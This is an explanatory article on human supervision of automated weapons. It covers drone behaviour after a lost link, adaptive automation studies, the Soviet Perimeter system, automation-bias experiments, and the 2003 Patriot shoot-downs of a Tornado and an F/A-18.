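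Distance is a convenient but sometimes misleading substitute for time. In the example, the interceptor has to launch by the time a missile flying at 300 metres per second is 6.7 km from the ship, or by the time one flying at 900 metres per second is 10 km away. If the crew set the trigger at 6.7 km for both, the interceptor would meet the faster missile 3.3 km from the ship instead of 5 km. The trigger range therefore has to depend on the speed and type of the track, and the computer may have either wrong.

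The reason the operator has not answered also matters. De Greef and Arciszewski mention distraction, tunnel vision and failure to notice the track, and in those cases a safety net is useful. But they also mention operators who have judged the track unimportant, or who are putting off a decision with far-reaching consequences. Those operators may be doing exactly what they should, and a timer would override them just as it would override an operator who had missed the track.

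No fielded weapon is publicly documented to treat an unanswered request for approval as permission to fire. Patriot's automatic mode has a similar effect, but the crew has to select it.

### Lost links

A remotely operated weapon needs some rule for what to do when it stops receiving signals. Radio links often flicker, so designers normally have it wait for a short time before it treats the link as lost. After that it can do one of four things:

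- Return to where it came from. The attack fails, and any enemy with a jammer can make it fail.
- Wait, by hovering or circling until the link comes back or the battery runs down.
- Continue to a target that the operator has already chosen. The operator can no longer call off the attack if a civilian walks up to the target.
- Search for a new target. The operator may have chosen the area, but the machine chooses what to hit.

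The enemy can usually cause this handover whenever it likes by jamming the link. Jamming protects the target if the weapon then returns or waits, but if it continues or searches, the attack goes ahead and the only person who could have stopped it is cut off. Designers therefore have a strong reason to make weapons continue or search on a heavily jammed battlefield. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, reports that Russia already uses drones and missiles whose guidance can continue after they lose the operator's signal.

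Continuing to a chosen target is the milder of the two, since a person has decided to attack and the machine only has to steer. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that crashes into its target, could pursue a selected target after losing the link, according to Just Security. A drone steering itself can still hit the wrong thing. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Anyone standing there could have been hit, even though the operator had chosen the target correctly.

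Searching leaves far more to the machine. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, an expert described an operator guiding a drone to the right area. If contact is then lost, the drone searches for the target and identifies it on its own. He warned that an error during a 200 km autonomous flight could make the drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. U.S. policy does not allow semi-autonomous weapons to search this way after losing contact.

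The Turkish Kargu-2 drone may have attacked this way in Libya. A 2021 United Nations report described drones engaging convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts took this to mean that the Kargu-2 had chosen its own targets. According to Just Security, the manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a person is meant to carry out the drone's strike missions.

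#### Operation Spiderweb

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with small drones. It had hidden the drones in the roofs of wooden cabins, which unsuspecting Russian drivers hauled to within a few kilometres of the targets. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Independent assessments in the first week identified about a dozen.

According to an SBU statement quoted by Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, some drones lost signal in flight and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route". The warhead then went off automatically after the drone touched a "specifically designated target". Taken at face value, the statement describes a weapon continuing to a target that a person had already chosen. UNN reported a consistent account from the SBU's head, Vasyl Maliuk, who said that each operator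 had a specific target aircraft allocated beforehand and a terrain model of the route to it.

The drones in Operation Spider's Web used ArduPilot, free autopilot software popular with hobbyists. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) credits it with keeping the drones on course when their pilots temporarily lost signal. This doesn't require artificial intelligence in the usual sense, since ArduPilot can fly a drone to a preplanned point and then either continue to the next one or wait for commands.

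Some commentators went further and called the drones fully autonomous. Weaver (2025), in *Walking Into Spiderwebs*, found no evidence for this. Weaver, a computer security researcher who builds small autonomous drones, noticed that the drones in the released videos flew at about 10 metres per second, although their frames could manage 40, and that one landed on an aircraft's wing. He took this as a sign that a person was steering them over a slow network connection. He also argued that an autonomous attack could have launched 20 drones at once instead of spacing them out. Just Security credits the drones with more abilities, including identifying and prioritising targets by computer vision, but agrees that operators selected the final targets.

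Weaver's evidence is good for the drones in the videos but weaker for those the SBU described, because a drone that had lost its link could not have sent back live video. So the operators may have steered most of the drones by hand while a few finished the attack on their own. In the quoted statement, the SBU does not say how many did so or whether any of them hit an aircraft, and nobody outside the SBU has verified the claim.

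#### The V2U and drones with no link to lose

Russia's V2U is a small propeller drone with a 2.9 kg warhead, first used in combat in February 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate says it can search for and select targets by itself and navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) presents these claims as unconfirmed.

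The most alarming report concerns Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist who inspects captured drones, said that seven V2Us flew there in May 2025, detected some vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market, and selected them as targets. According to Long War Journal, if the targets were civilian and the drones found them unaided, the software may be unable to tell civilians from soldiers, or somebody may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because both armies use them. A simpler possibility is that a person picked the market, since V2Us at that time carried a mobile-phone modem that let an operator fly them manually.

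Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026) reported that in September 2025 Beskrestnov said he had seen three captured V2Us without the modem and that the drone no longer had any communication channel. Because such a drone never has a link, it cannot react to losing one. The crew gives up both approval and veto at launch, and there is no control signal to jam.

The same is true of the Molniya, another cheap Russian drone, if Ukrainian investigators are right about an attack in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. The attack killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Operators had reportedly sent the drone to a petrol station and left it to select the exact target, probably propane tanks. Kramer writes in The New York Times that it crashed into a wall before reaching the station and exploded.

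The investigators found no antennas on the drones, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone following a preprogrammed route would not need them either. The better evidence is an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer. The Ukrainian experts say its code showed what kinds of objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article does not show the one that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that if the findings hold up, this would be the first documented case of civilians dying in a Russian attack of this type.

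Ukraine has reportedly done something similar. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist, reports that a drone manufacturer confirmed that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut about two years earlier with instructions to destroy everything they met, and killed two Russian soldiers. That was a one-off test, and in June 2026 Beskrestnov still described software that picks a target and decides to attack as in the early stages of combat testing on both sides, according to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*.

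In all three cases, people chose to send out a weapon they could not stop, so the machine did not take control from an unwilling crew.

### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation comes closest to a weapon that fires because nobody is paying attention. The machine monitors how much work the operator has, takes over some of it when there is too much, and gives it back when things calm down. Too little work is also dangerous, because a bored operator stops following the situation. The aim is to keep the operator between the two. (By this logic, an operator whose mind has wandered during a quiet watch needs more to do, so letting the machine take over would make her problem worse.)

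All of this depends on what triggers the machine to step in. It could step in when the operator asks for help, but an overloaded operator probably won't ask. Researchers have tried four other types of trigger.

The simplest trigger for an automatic takeover is a critical event. For example, a safety net can take over when a missile reaches a set range without being engaged. This doesn't require measuring the operator, but it also doesn't show why she hasn't acted.

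The machine can instead monitor the operator's performance. In laboratories, researchers often give people an artificial second task and switch to automatic control when they start doing it badly. A warship's crew cannot stop to do artificial tasks during an attack, so the machine has to measure their performance on their real work. This work provides only a few measurable events per minute, and reaction times vary widely.

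Bodily measures such as heart rate or brain activity give a continuous signal, but the body responds only after the workload has risen, and a person making an extra effort may show strain while performing well. *The role of operator state assessment in adaptive automation*, a Dutch defence study, notes that operators constantly adapt to the demands of a task, so if the task also adapts to the operator, the combination is likely to become unstable. For example, the machine might take six tracks from a strained operator, detect that she has relaxed, and return them when she no longer remembers what they are, which would strain her again.

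The last type is a workload model, which estimates from the situation how hard the operator is working. De Greef and Arciszewski use a model with three factors: the share of time she is occupied, which should not exceed 70 to 80%; the difficulty of the thinking; and how often she has to switch between tasks. They estimate these from the number of tracks and how many are unknown, suspect or hostile.

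#### The Dutch naval system

Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft (2009), in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, wanted to help smaller crews cope with larger amounts of information. In their approach, the person and the machine each build a separate picture of the surroundings, with their own view of what every track is and whose side it is on. The machine can then have one of four levels of authority over a task:

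- ADVICE: it shows its opinion when asked.
- CONSENT: it warns the operator when the two pictures differ.
- VETO: it acts on its own picture and alerts the operator, who can intervene.
- SYSTEM: it takes over the task entirely.

The machine can reduce an operator's workload by moving some tracks to a higher level of automation while leaving the rest with her. It times the move using a workload model and two signs of falling performance: slower reactions to its warnings and a growing number of differences between the two pictures.

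The second sign could be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose the machine wrongly labels five friendly aircraft as hostile and the operator correctly keeps them as friendly. The number of differences rises by five, which the machine treats as evidence that she is falling behind. If it then takes over identification, it replaces her correct labels with its wrong ones. The researchers know that operator and machine will sometimes disagree for good reasons, and they do not rely on this sign alone. But disagreement with the machine is also the main evidence that an operator is still checking its work.

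#### What the experiments found

De Greef and Arciszewski report two experiments. In the first, 18 university students defended a simulated ship, classifying and identifying every track within 38 nautical miles and shooting at those that dived towards it. The researchers gave them three scenarios:

| Scenario | Tracks | Hostile tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Underload | 9 | 1 |
| Normal | 19 | 7 |
| Overload | 34 | 16 |

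Every 100 seconds, the students rated their workload from one to five. The ratings rose from each scenario to the next (*p* < 0.001 for the overall effect, with data from 17 students because one log failed). This supports using the number and behaviour of tracks to estimate workload. However, the researchers raised the total and the number of hostile tracks together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The experiment also did not test what happens when a machine takes over.

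In the second experiment, four warfare officers and four of their assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy worked at a realistic console connected to a simulated ship. After a day of instruction and practice, they ran four scenarios of about 20 minutes each. Two involved conventional air and surface warfare, and the other two involved smugglers and a possible terrorist attack. Participants performed clearly better when the console adapted to the operator, while their workload ratings and trust stayed about the same. The chapter doesn't give the size of the improvement, and with only eight participants, it would be hard to predict how a whole fleet would perform.

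In the runs without adaptation, the officers fell behind in the smuggling scenarios, which contained more ambiguous tracks. They left more tracks waiting for a first look, responded more slowly to identification warnings, and let more warnings pile up. Yet they did not rate these scenarios as harder (*p* = 0.31). The researchers suggest that the officers kept their workload comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of leaving other tracks unidentified. One officer said he should have given the maximum rating for much of the time, because he had not got all the work done.

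So a system that waited for these officers to feel overloaded would have stepped in too late or not at all. Monitoring only their performance would have made it step in too readily. Warfare officers left more warnings unanswered than their assistants did, mostly in the harder scenarios. The researchers attributed this to officers being trained to concentrate on the dangerous cases and leave the easy ones to an assistant, whom they didn't have in this experiment. A system that counted unanswered warnings would have rated the officers as coping worse than the assistants, even though officers have more responsibility for the ship.

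This research makes it plausible that a machine could take over part of an air-defence engagement when an operator fell behind, but it does not show that any navy has let a machine fire that way. The simulated ship had no real weapons, and the published measures mostly concern identification. A secret program could exist, but Patriot and Aegis, the best-documented supervised weapons, do not need to detect inattention because their fully automatic modes do not wait for the operator.

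### Perimeter

The Soviet Union faced a similar problem on a far larger scale, because it needed a way to retaliate even if a nuclear attack had killed everyone who could give the order. Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand" in the West, entered service in 1985 and could pass on the authority to launch the country's nuclear missiles. It does not pick targets and is not a supervised weapon in the usual sense.

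The most detailed accounts come from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command systems, and from David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on him. In these accounts, launch authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker if three conditions held: the leadership had switched the system on in a crisis, contact with the high command had failed, and sensors for light, radiation and ground shock indicated nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The officers could then launch command missiles, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

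On this account, Perimeter was semi-automatic. Hoffman writes that Soviet planners also considered and rejected a version in which computers alone would order the launch. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command who described the system publicly in 1993, stressed that orders from the command missiles could fire the other missiles without any action by the local crews. The two accounts are compatible, because a few people in one bunker could decide to launch and a machine could do everything after that.

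Other insiders contradict them. In interviews with the American researcher John Hines in the early 1990s, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer of the Soviet missile forces, described command missiles that sensors could launch automatically. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told Hines that designers had developed such a version but the military rejected it. The testimony for a human decision is more detailed, but it comes from a few people describing a secret system, and outsiders cannot check how it was wired. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but he did not make clear how automatic it is now.

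Requiring several conditions makes a false alarm much less likely if they fail independently. If a crisis brought a 1% chance of losing contact by accident and a 1% chance of the sensors being wrong, the chance of both would be one in 10,000. But a single event could cause both. An accidental nuclear explosion near a command centre would cut communications and set off the sensors at the same time, and the officers in the bunker would have few other ways to find out what had happened.

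Yarynich nevertheless thought that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. A leader who receives a doubtful warning of incoming missiles has only minutes to decide whether to launch before they arrive. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed, he can wait to see whether the warning is real.

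## What a supervisor can still catch

A person supervising a weapon in automatic mode can still prevent a wrongful engagement if she notices that a track needs checking, judges correctly that the system is wrong about it, and stops the shot or aborts the missile in time. If she fails at any of these steps, the system fires just as it would with nobody at the console.

### The chance of a successful veto

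Suppose the operator notices 80% of the tracks that the system is about to fire at by mistake. She judges 70% of those correctly, and of the ones she judges correctly she manages to stop 60% in time. Her chance of stopping any given wrong shot is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336,

or about one in three. The three figures are only illustrative. Each would sound fairly good in an inspection report, yet together they let two wrong shots in three go ahead. An operator who noticed everything and never misjudged a track would still stop only 60%. To stop nine wrong shots in ten, she would have to succeed about 97% of the time at every step.

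The same operator prevents far more wrong shots in semi-automatic mode. There, a wrong shot happens only if she looks at the track, misjudges it and approves it in time, which has a chance of 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.144. If she misjudges real missiles equally often, the two modes compare like this:

| Mode | Wrong shots stopped | Real missiles fired at |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic (she has a veto) | 34% | 86% |
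| Semi-automatic (she must approve) | 86% | 34% |

Her abilities are the same in both rows, so the whole difference comes from what the system does when she is distracted or late.

The three chances also tend to fall together. Suppose half of the system's mistakes come on quiet days, when each chance is 0.9, and half come during raids, when the chances are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The averages are still 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but the operator stops 73% of wrong shots on quiet days and about 10% during raids. Crews turn to automatic fire mainly because of raids, so an exercise on a quiet day would greatly overstate how often the veto works when crews use that mode.

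### Noticing

*The Human Side of Automation*, a U.S. Army Research Laboratory report on air defence (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), cites vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people struggle to keep watching a source of information for more than about half an hour when little is happening. Designers often try to keep operators alert by making them write a log, but people can make the entries without thinking about what they mean.

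Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, raised the problem with the laboratory in 2004. Hawley quotes him describing a Patriot operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Vigilance research applies only partly to supervised weapons. Its findings concern people waiting for a rare signal, whereas a weapon's console can sound an alarm whenever a new track appears, which helps a bored operator pay attention. But no alarm sounds when the system mislabels the track, since a system that could detect the error could also correct it. When a person fails to act because the automation raised no alert, researchers call it an error of omission.

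A raid creates the opposite problem. In the earlier example, the operator had time to check only four tracks. If eight appear at once and one is a friendly aircraft, she has at best an even chance of checking it, unless something distinguishes it from the others. Replacing 0.8 with 0.5 lowers her chance of a successful veto from 34% to 21%. With 16 tracks, it falls to about 10%.

The Dutch warfare officers who tested an adaptive console fell behind in much the same way when more of the tracks were ambiguous. Automation may not relieve this pressure. Hawley notes that operators of automated systems often have less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to monitor, because the systems have more parts.

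### Judging whether the machine is wrong

An operator who notices a doubtful track still has to decide whether to believe the system. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes her more likely to believe it. Deferring to a good machine is often the right choice, so this bias need not come from laziness.

Suppose the system labels 99% of tracks correctly and the operator, checking independently, is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 tracks, the system mislabels 10, and she catches 9 of them. She also wrongly disputes 99 of the 990 it labels correctly. So when they disagree, the system is right about 92% of the time. An operator who learns this from experience may sensibly stop disputing its labels, and then she catches none of the 10 errors.

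She can do much better if she knows where the system is weak. If it mislabels 30% of aircraft in one corner of the airspace, her objections there will be right about 79% of the time. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, call this situation-specific trust. They doubt that even well-prepared operators can always manage it, and they want developers to be "brutally honest" about when the automation fails.

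Experiments suggest that good automation makes people worse at catching its mistakes. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman studied how people work with imperfect aids in simulated command. According to Hawley and colleagues' summary of their 2002 work, the more reliable the automation was, the more damage it did when it failed, and people checked the underlying information less carefully when the aid recommended a decision. Lyell and Coiera reviewed the literature in 2016 and found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

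Poor automation doesn't solve the problem, though. In 2005, Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder found that people could manage an imperfect aid if somebody warned them how and why it went wrong, but that an aid less than 75% reliable was worse than none.

#### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily a machine can persuade people to abandon their own judgement. Participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its answer, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could be wrong, and its advice was random. Each participant did this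 12 times and never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final identification correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed the decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

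In the second experiment, participants were less accurate than a coin toss after the robot disagreed with them. The robot's human appearance hardly mattered. A version that only showed its answer in a text box, which is closer to a weapon's console, still changed 65.1% of identifications.

These figures probably overstate how often a trained operator would give in. The images flashed by so fast that people were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and those who kept their answers had been more confident than those who changed them. Participants were also less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. That is encouraging, because the most dangerous case for a supervised weapon is when the machine labels something hostile that the operator thinks is friendly. Holbrook and colleagues also say that the task bears no resemblance to real military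 procedures.

In one respect, however, the experiment gave people more opportunity to use their judgement than automatic mode does. Each participant had to answer again and then choose whether to fire, and she could study the image for as long as she liked, whereas a weapon in automatic mode doesn't wait for an answer.

#### Experience and military training

A little knowledge of AI can make people defer to it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify a target, receive advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then reconsider. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same pattern holds for weapons, a short introductory course could leave a crew more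 trusting of the machine than no course would.

Newer studies have asked military people similar questions. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a May 2025 study that gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

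West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and high-stakes decisions, which may explain the result, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The academy also selects its students, and only 45% of invited cadets completed the survey. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military average today.

*Black Box Warfare*, a larger study, found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants distrusted the system's recommendations too readily, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations,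 they became less averse and assessed the advice more thoughtfully.

People may be more careful in an experiment than in a war. According to a passage quoted by a reader of the blog, the Israeli study mentions reports that operators using Lavender, a system that generated targets in Gaza, approved some suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting on this was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, commanders made the important decision before any operator looked at a target.

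*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer study, in which 62 American cadets each worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months in a realistic command exercise. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between losing soldiers and losing civilians. Thirty of the 62 changed their answers when the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again when the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians.

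After the robot's advice, 20 of 41 cadets changed their minds, and 10 of 21 did after the human's, almost the same proportion. So some of what looks like excessive trust in machines may be an ordinary willingness to take advice. The study had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The dilemma also had no factually correct answer, unlike the question of whether a track is an airliner.

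The studies from 2025 and 2026 make it hard to assume that soldiers will simply obey the machine. They do not show that soldiers would be good at vetoing it, because participants judged advice and did not have to interrupt a weapon about to fire. Aversion to the machine could also lead operators to stop more correct shots. Suppose a distrustful operator rejects 90% of the wrong shots she examines instead of 70%, but also rejects 50% of the shots at real missiles she examines instead of 30%. If the other two chances stay the same, she stops 43% of all wrong shots, up from 34%, and 24% of all shots at real missiles, up from 14%.

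### Acting in time

Cummings, a researcher on human supervision of automation, writes in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that Patriot operators in 2003 had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and that their displays were confusing and often wrong. The operator in the earlier example needs 15 seconds to check a track, so with ten seconds she would have to either veto before finishing her check or let the weapon fire.

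Cummings calls this kind of veto management by exception. An operator who steps in early has little evidence to justify blocking a shot at what may be a real missile, but if she waits for better evidence, she may have too little time left to use it.

She may also need time to work out what is going on. Situation awareness is the human-factors term for seeing the relevant objects, understanding what they mean and anticipating what they will do next. A person who has been tracking every aircraft for an hour already has most of this, while someone who has been watching the system do it may have to build it from nothing. According to Hawley, people who no longer perform a task themselves are slower to detect an abnormal situation and take longer to regain control.

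A few seconds can decide whether an operator aborts in time. In the earlier example, a system that fires as soon as it detects a target 25 km away leaves about 21 seconds until the interceptor hits. An operator who starts checking the track immediately and takes 15 seconds has six seconds left to abort. If she first needs ten seconds to understand what else is in the sky, she finishes checking four seconds after the hit. A system that waits for the last useful moment to launch gives her about 67 seconds in all, so she can still abort in time after the same ten-second delay.

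Laboratory research suggests that the difficulty of taking back control depends on which part of the job the machine has been doing. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a study using a simulated control task, found that people recovered less well from an automation failure when they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. But when the machine only chose among the options, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness, although their performance improved only slightly. Other experiments compared three increasingly automated aids. People had trouble returning to manual work only after using the most automated one, but they showed automation bias with all three.

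Patriot's automatic mode takes over the decision and the launch, so these findings suggest that its operators would be slow to step in, but they don't show by how many seconds. Stopping one shot is also simpler than taking over a whole control task, because the operator only has to give one order. She still needs to know which track the order concerns and which mode the system is in.

Operators can also lose their skills through long use of automation. Hawley points to airline pilots who lose basic flying proficiency because they rely heavily on automated controls. An air-defence operator who has never run an engagement by hand may not have acquired the skill. Hawley and colleagues ask whether crews can learn the job at all on equipment that does most of it for them, or whether they should start on less automated equipment.

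### When a crew adds nothing

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Such a crew has almost no chance of judging correctly, so the product in the calculation is close to zero however alert and quick its members are. This is true whatever the system's official mode, even with a person at the console.

His wording grew firmer over time. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he wrote only that poorly trained operators and extensive automation "can result in" such a system. By 2017 he doubted that even good training would be enough. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this job, and thought it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

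Hawley's evidence is unusually direct. He investigated the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, spent years afterwards working with crews, and had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992. But he did not compare trained and untrained crews under controlled conditions, and two accidents cannot show how often crews succeed. The claim is also too strong if read literally, because a novice can still notice that a supposed missile is flying like an airliner, or obey a shouted order to hold fire. It is more defensible as a warning against counting the person at the console as a safeguard before anyone has tested her.

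It also gives a clearer meaning to "positive human control", the requirement that Hawley thought officials had never properly defined. In 2006 his own team proposed that a person has positive control only if the decision to shoot or not results from conscious problem solving, rather than from uncritically accepting the system's recommendation. A crew that lets a shot go ahead without thinking fails that test even if the shot is correct.

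#### How much training and displays can help

Patriot crews of that period had little time to learn the work. Hawley and colleagues compared them with Israeli Patriot crews and American air traffic controllers:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| U.S. Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| U.S. Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| U.S. en-route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

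The enlisted operators spent more than half of their initial specialist course on maintenance. The longer periods include on-the-job experience as well as classes, and Israeli officers had to keep passing practical examinations or lose their place on alert crews. Hawley and colleagues put the minimum for an entry-level expert at about 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time instruction. These figures are 20 years old and measure only preparation, not whether Israeli crews stopped more wrong shots.

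Hawley's team later tried a different kind of training with members of a working Patriot unit. Expert operators taught them through deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on difficult cases with close feedback, instead of drilling them in fixed procedures. *Not by widgets alone* reports that the training worked well and that participants received it well, but gives no numbers. Units then bought more training equipment but adopted little of the method.

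The Israeli targeting experiments suggest that better displays can also make a correct judgement more likely, since explanations made people weigh the system's advice more carefully. But explanations take time to read, and a good explanation for a wrong answer could make that answer more convincing. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also recommends better training, design and procedures. However, its study of Airbus and Boeing found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

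Workload also affects what a supervisor can catch. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people performed better when control of a task moved between person and machine than when it stayed with either one. Moving control in this way, called adaptive automation, could keep operators in practice during quiet periods.

Unlike the people in most of these experiments, the members of a trained crew know the equipment, can question one another and may have information from headquarters that the machine lacks. But they also face conditions that short experiments leave out, such as long watches, fear, and commanders who have told them to trust the system. Holbrook's robot disagreed with people half the time and was wrong at random, while a real air-defence system may be right for months before its first serious mistake. The findings on reliable aids suggest that a crew could find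 that mistake harder to catch, despite being better trained.

More simulator practice helps with mistakes that instructors have anticipated. Hawley points out that skilled intervention matters most in extreme situations, which are the hardest to reproduce in training. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its Patriot courses and taught operators to question how the system had classified a track. Crews still had similar incidents in later tests of Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

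## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the American-led invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two allied jets within eleven days, killing three airmen. Between the two shoot-downs, an American pilot fired at a Patriot battery that he mistook for an Iraqi one. The Army later used these mistakes in Patriot training.

| Local date | Aircraft | What the Patriot display showed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
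| March 23 | British Tornado GR4A | An anti-radiation missile | Both crew members died |
| March 24 | U.S. Air Force F-16 | Not public | The F-16 damaged the battery's radar and hurt nobody |
| April 2 | U.S. Navy F/A-18C | A ballistic missile | The pilot died |

The Patriot units' job was to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the U.S. Secretary of Defense independent advice. The units could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In both shoot-downs, the soldiers thought they were facing a missile.

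### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on March 23. (It was still March 22 in Britain, so some accounts give that date.) The pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

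A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. The display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. An IFF challenge brought no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. It launched a missile, as the rules of engagement allowed, and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams instantly.

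Patriot's computer assigned the symbol using classification criteria that covered an object's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they were very broad. The Ministry of Defence did not publish the actual criteria, but as an illustration, suppose one missile dives at 250 metres per second and another at 800. A rule that covers both has to accept every speed in between, and many jets can fly at 250. When the Tornado started down towards its base, its flight profile met the criteria. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

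A short delay would probably have saved the aircraft. The board expected the system would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. Waiting would also have seemed dangerous to a crew who believed a missile was about to hit their radar.

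Both the Tornado and the Patriot battery had IFF problems. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before engine start and found it working, but the board had no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, although loading them could have helped only if the fault had left Mode 1 working.

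The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. It reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that with this picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. Planners had set the return route without allowing for the positions of the Patriot batteries. A crew could follow the procedure for a failed IFF only if it knew about the failure.

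U.S. Central Command, which oversaw the American investigation, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. But a missing reply cannot by itself explain why the computer labelled a jet as a missile.

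#### Did a person approve the shot?

The British board used "autonomous" much as the U.S. Army does, for a battery working without its normal links to headquarters. Some accounts, however, give the impression that the Patriot battery fired by itself. FlightGlobal (2004) wrote that the system was in "autonomous mode", and the Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol during the war as "largely automatic".

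According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the crew had a minute to decide and "launched the missile", and the outcome would probably have been different if it had delayed firing. The summary doesn't name the firing mode, so some doubt remains, but the evidence strongly suggests that a person approved the shot, rather than that the system fired because nobody stopped it.

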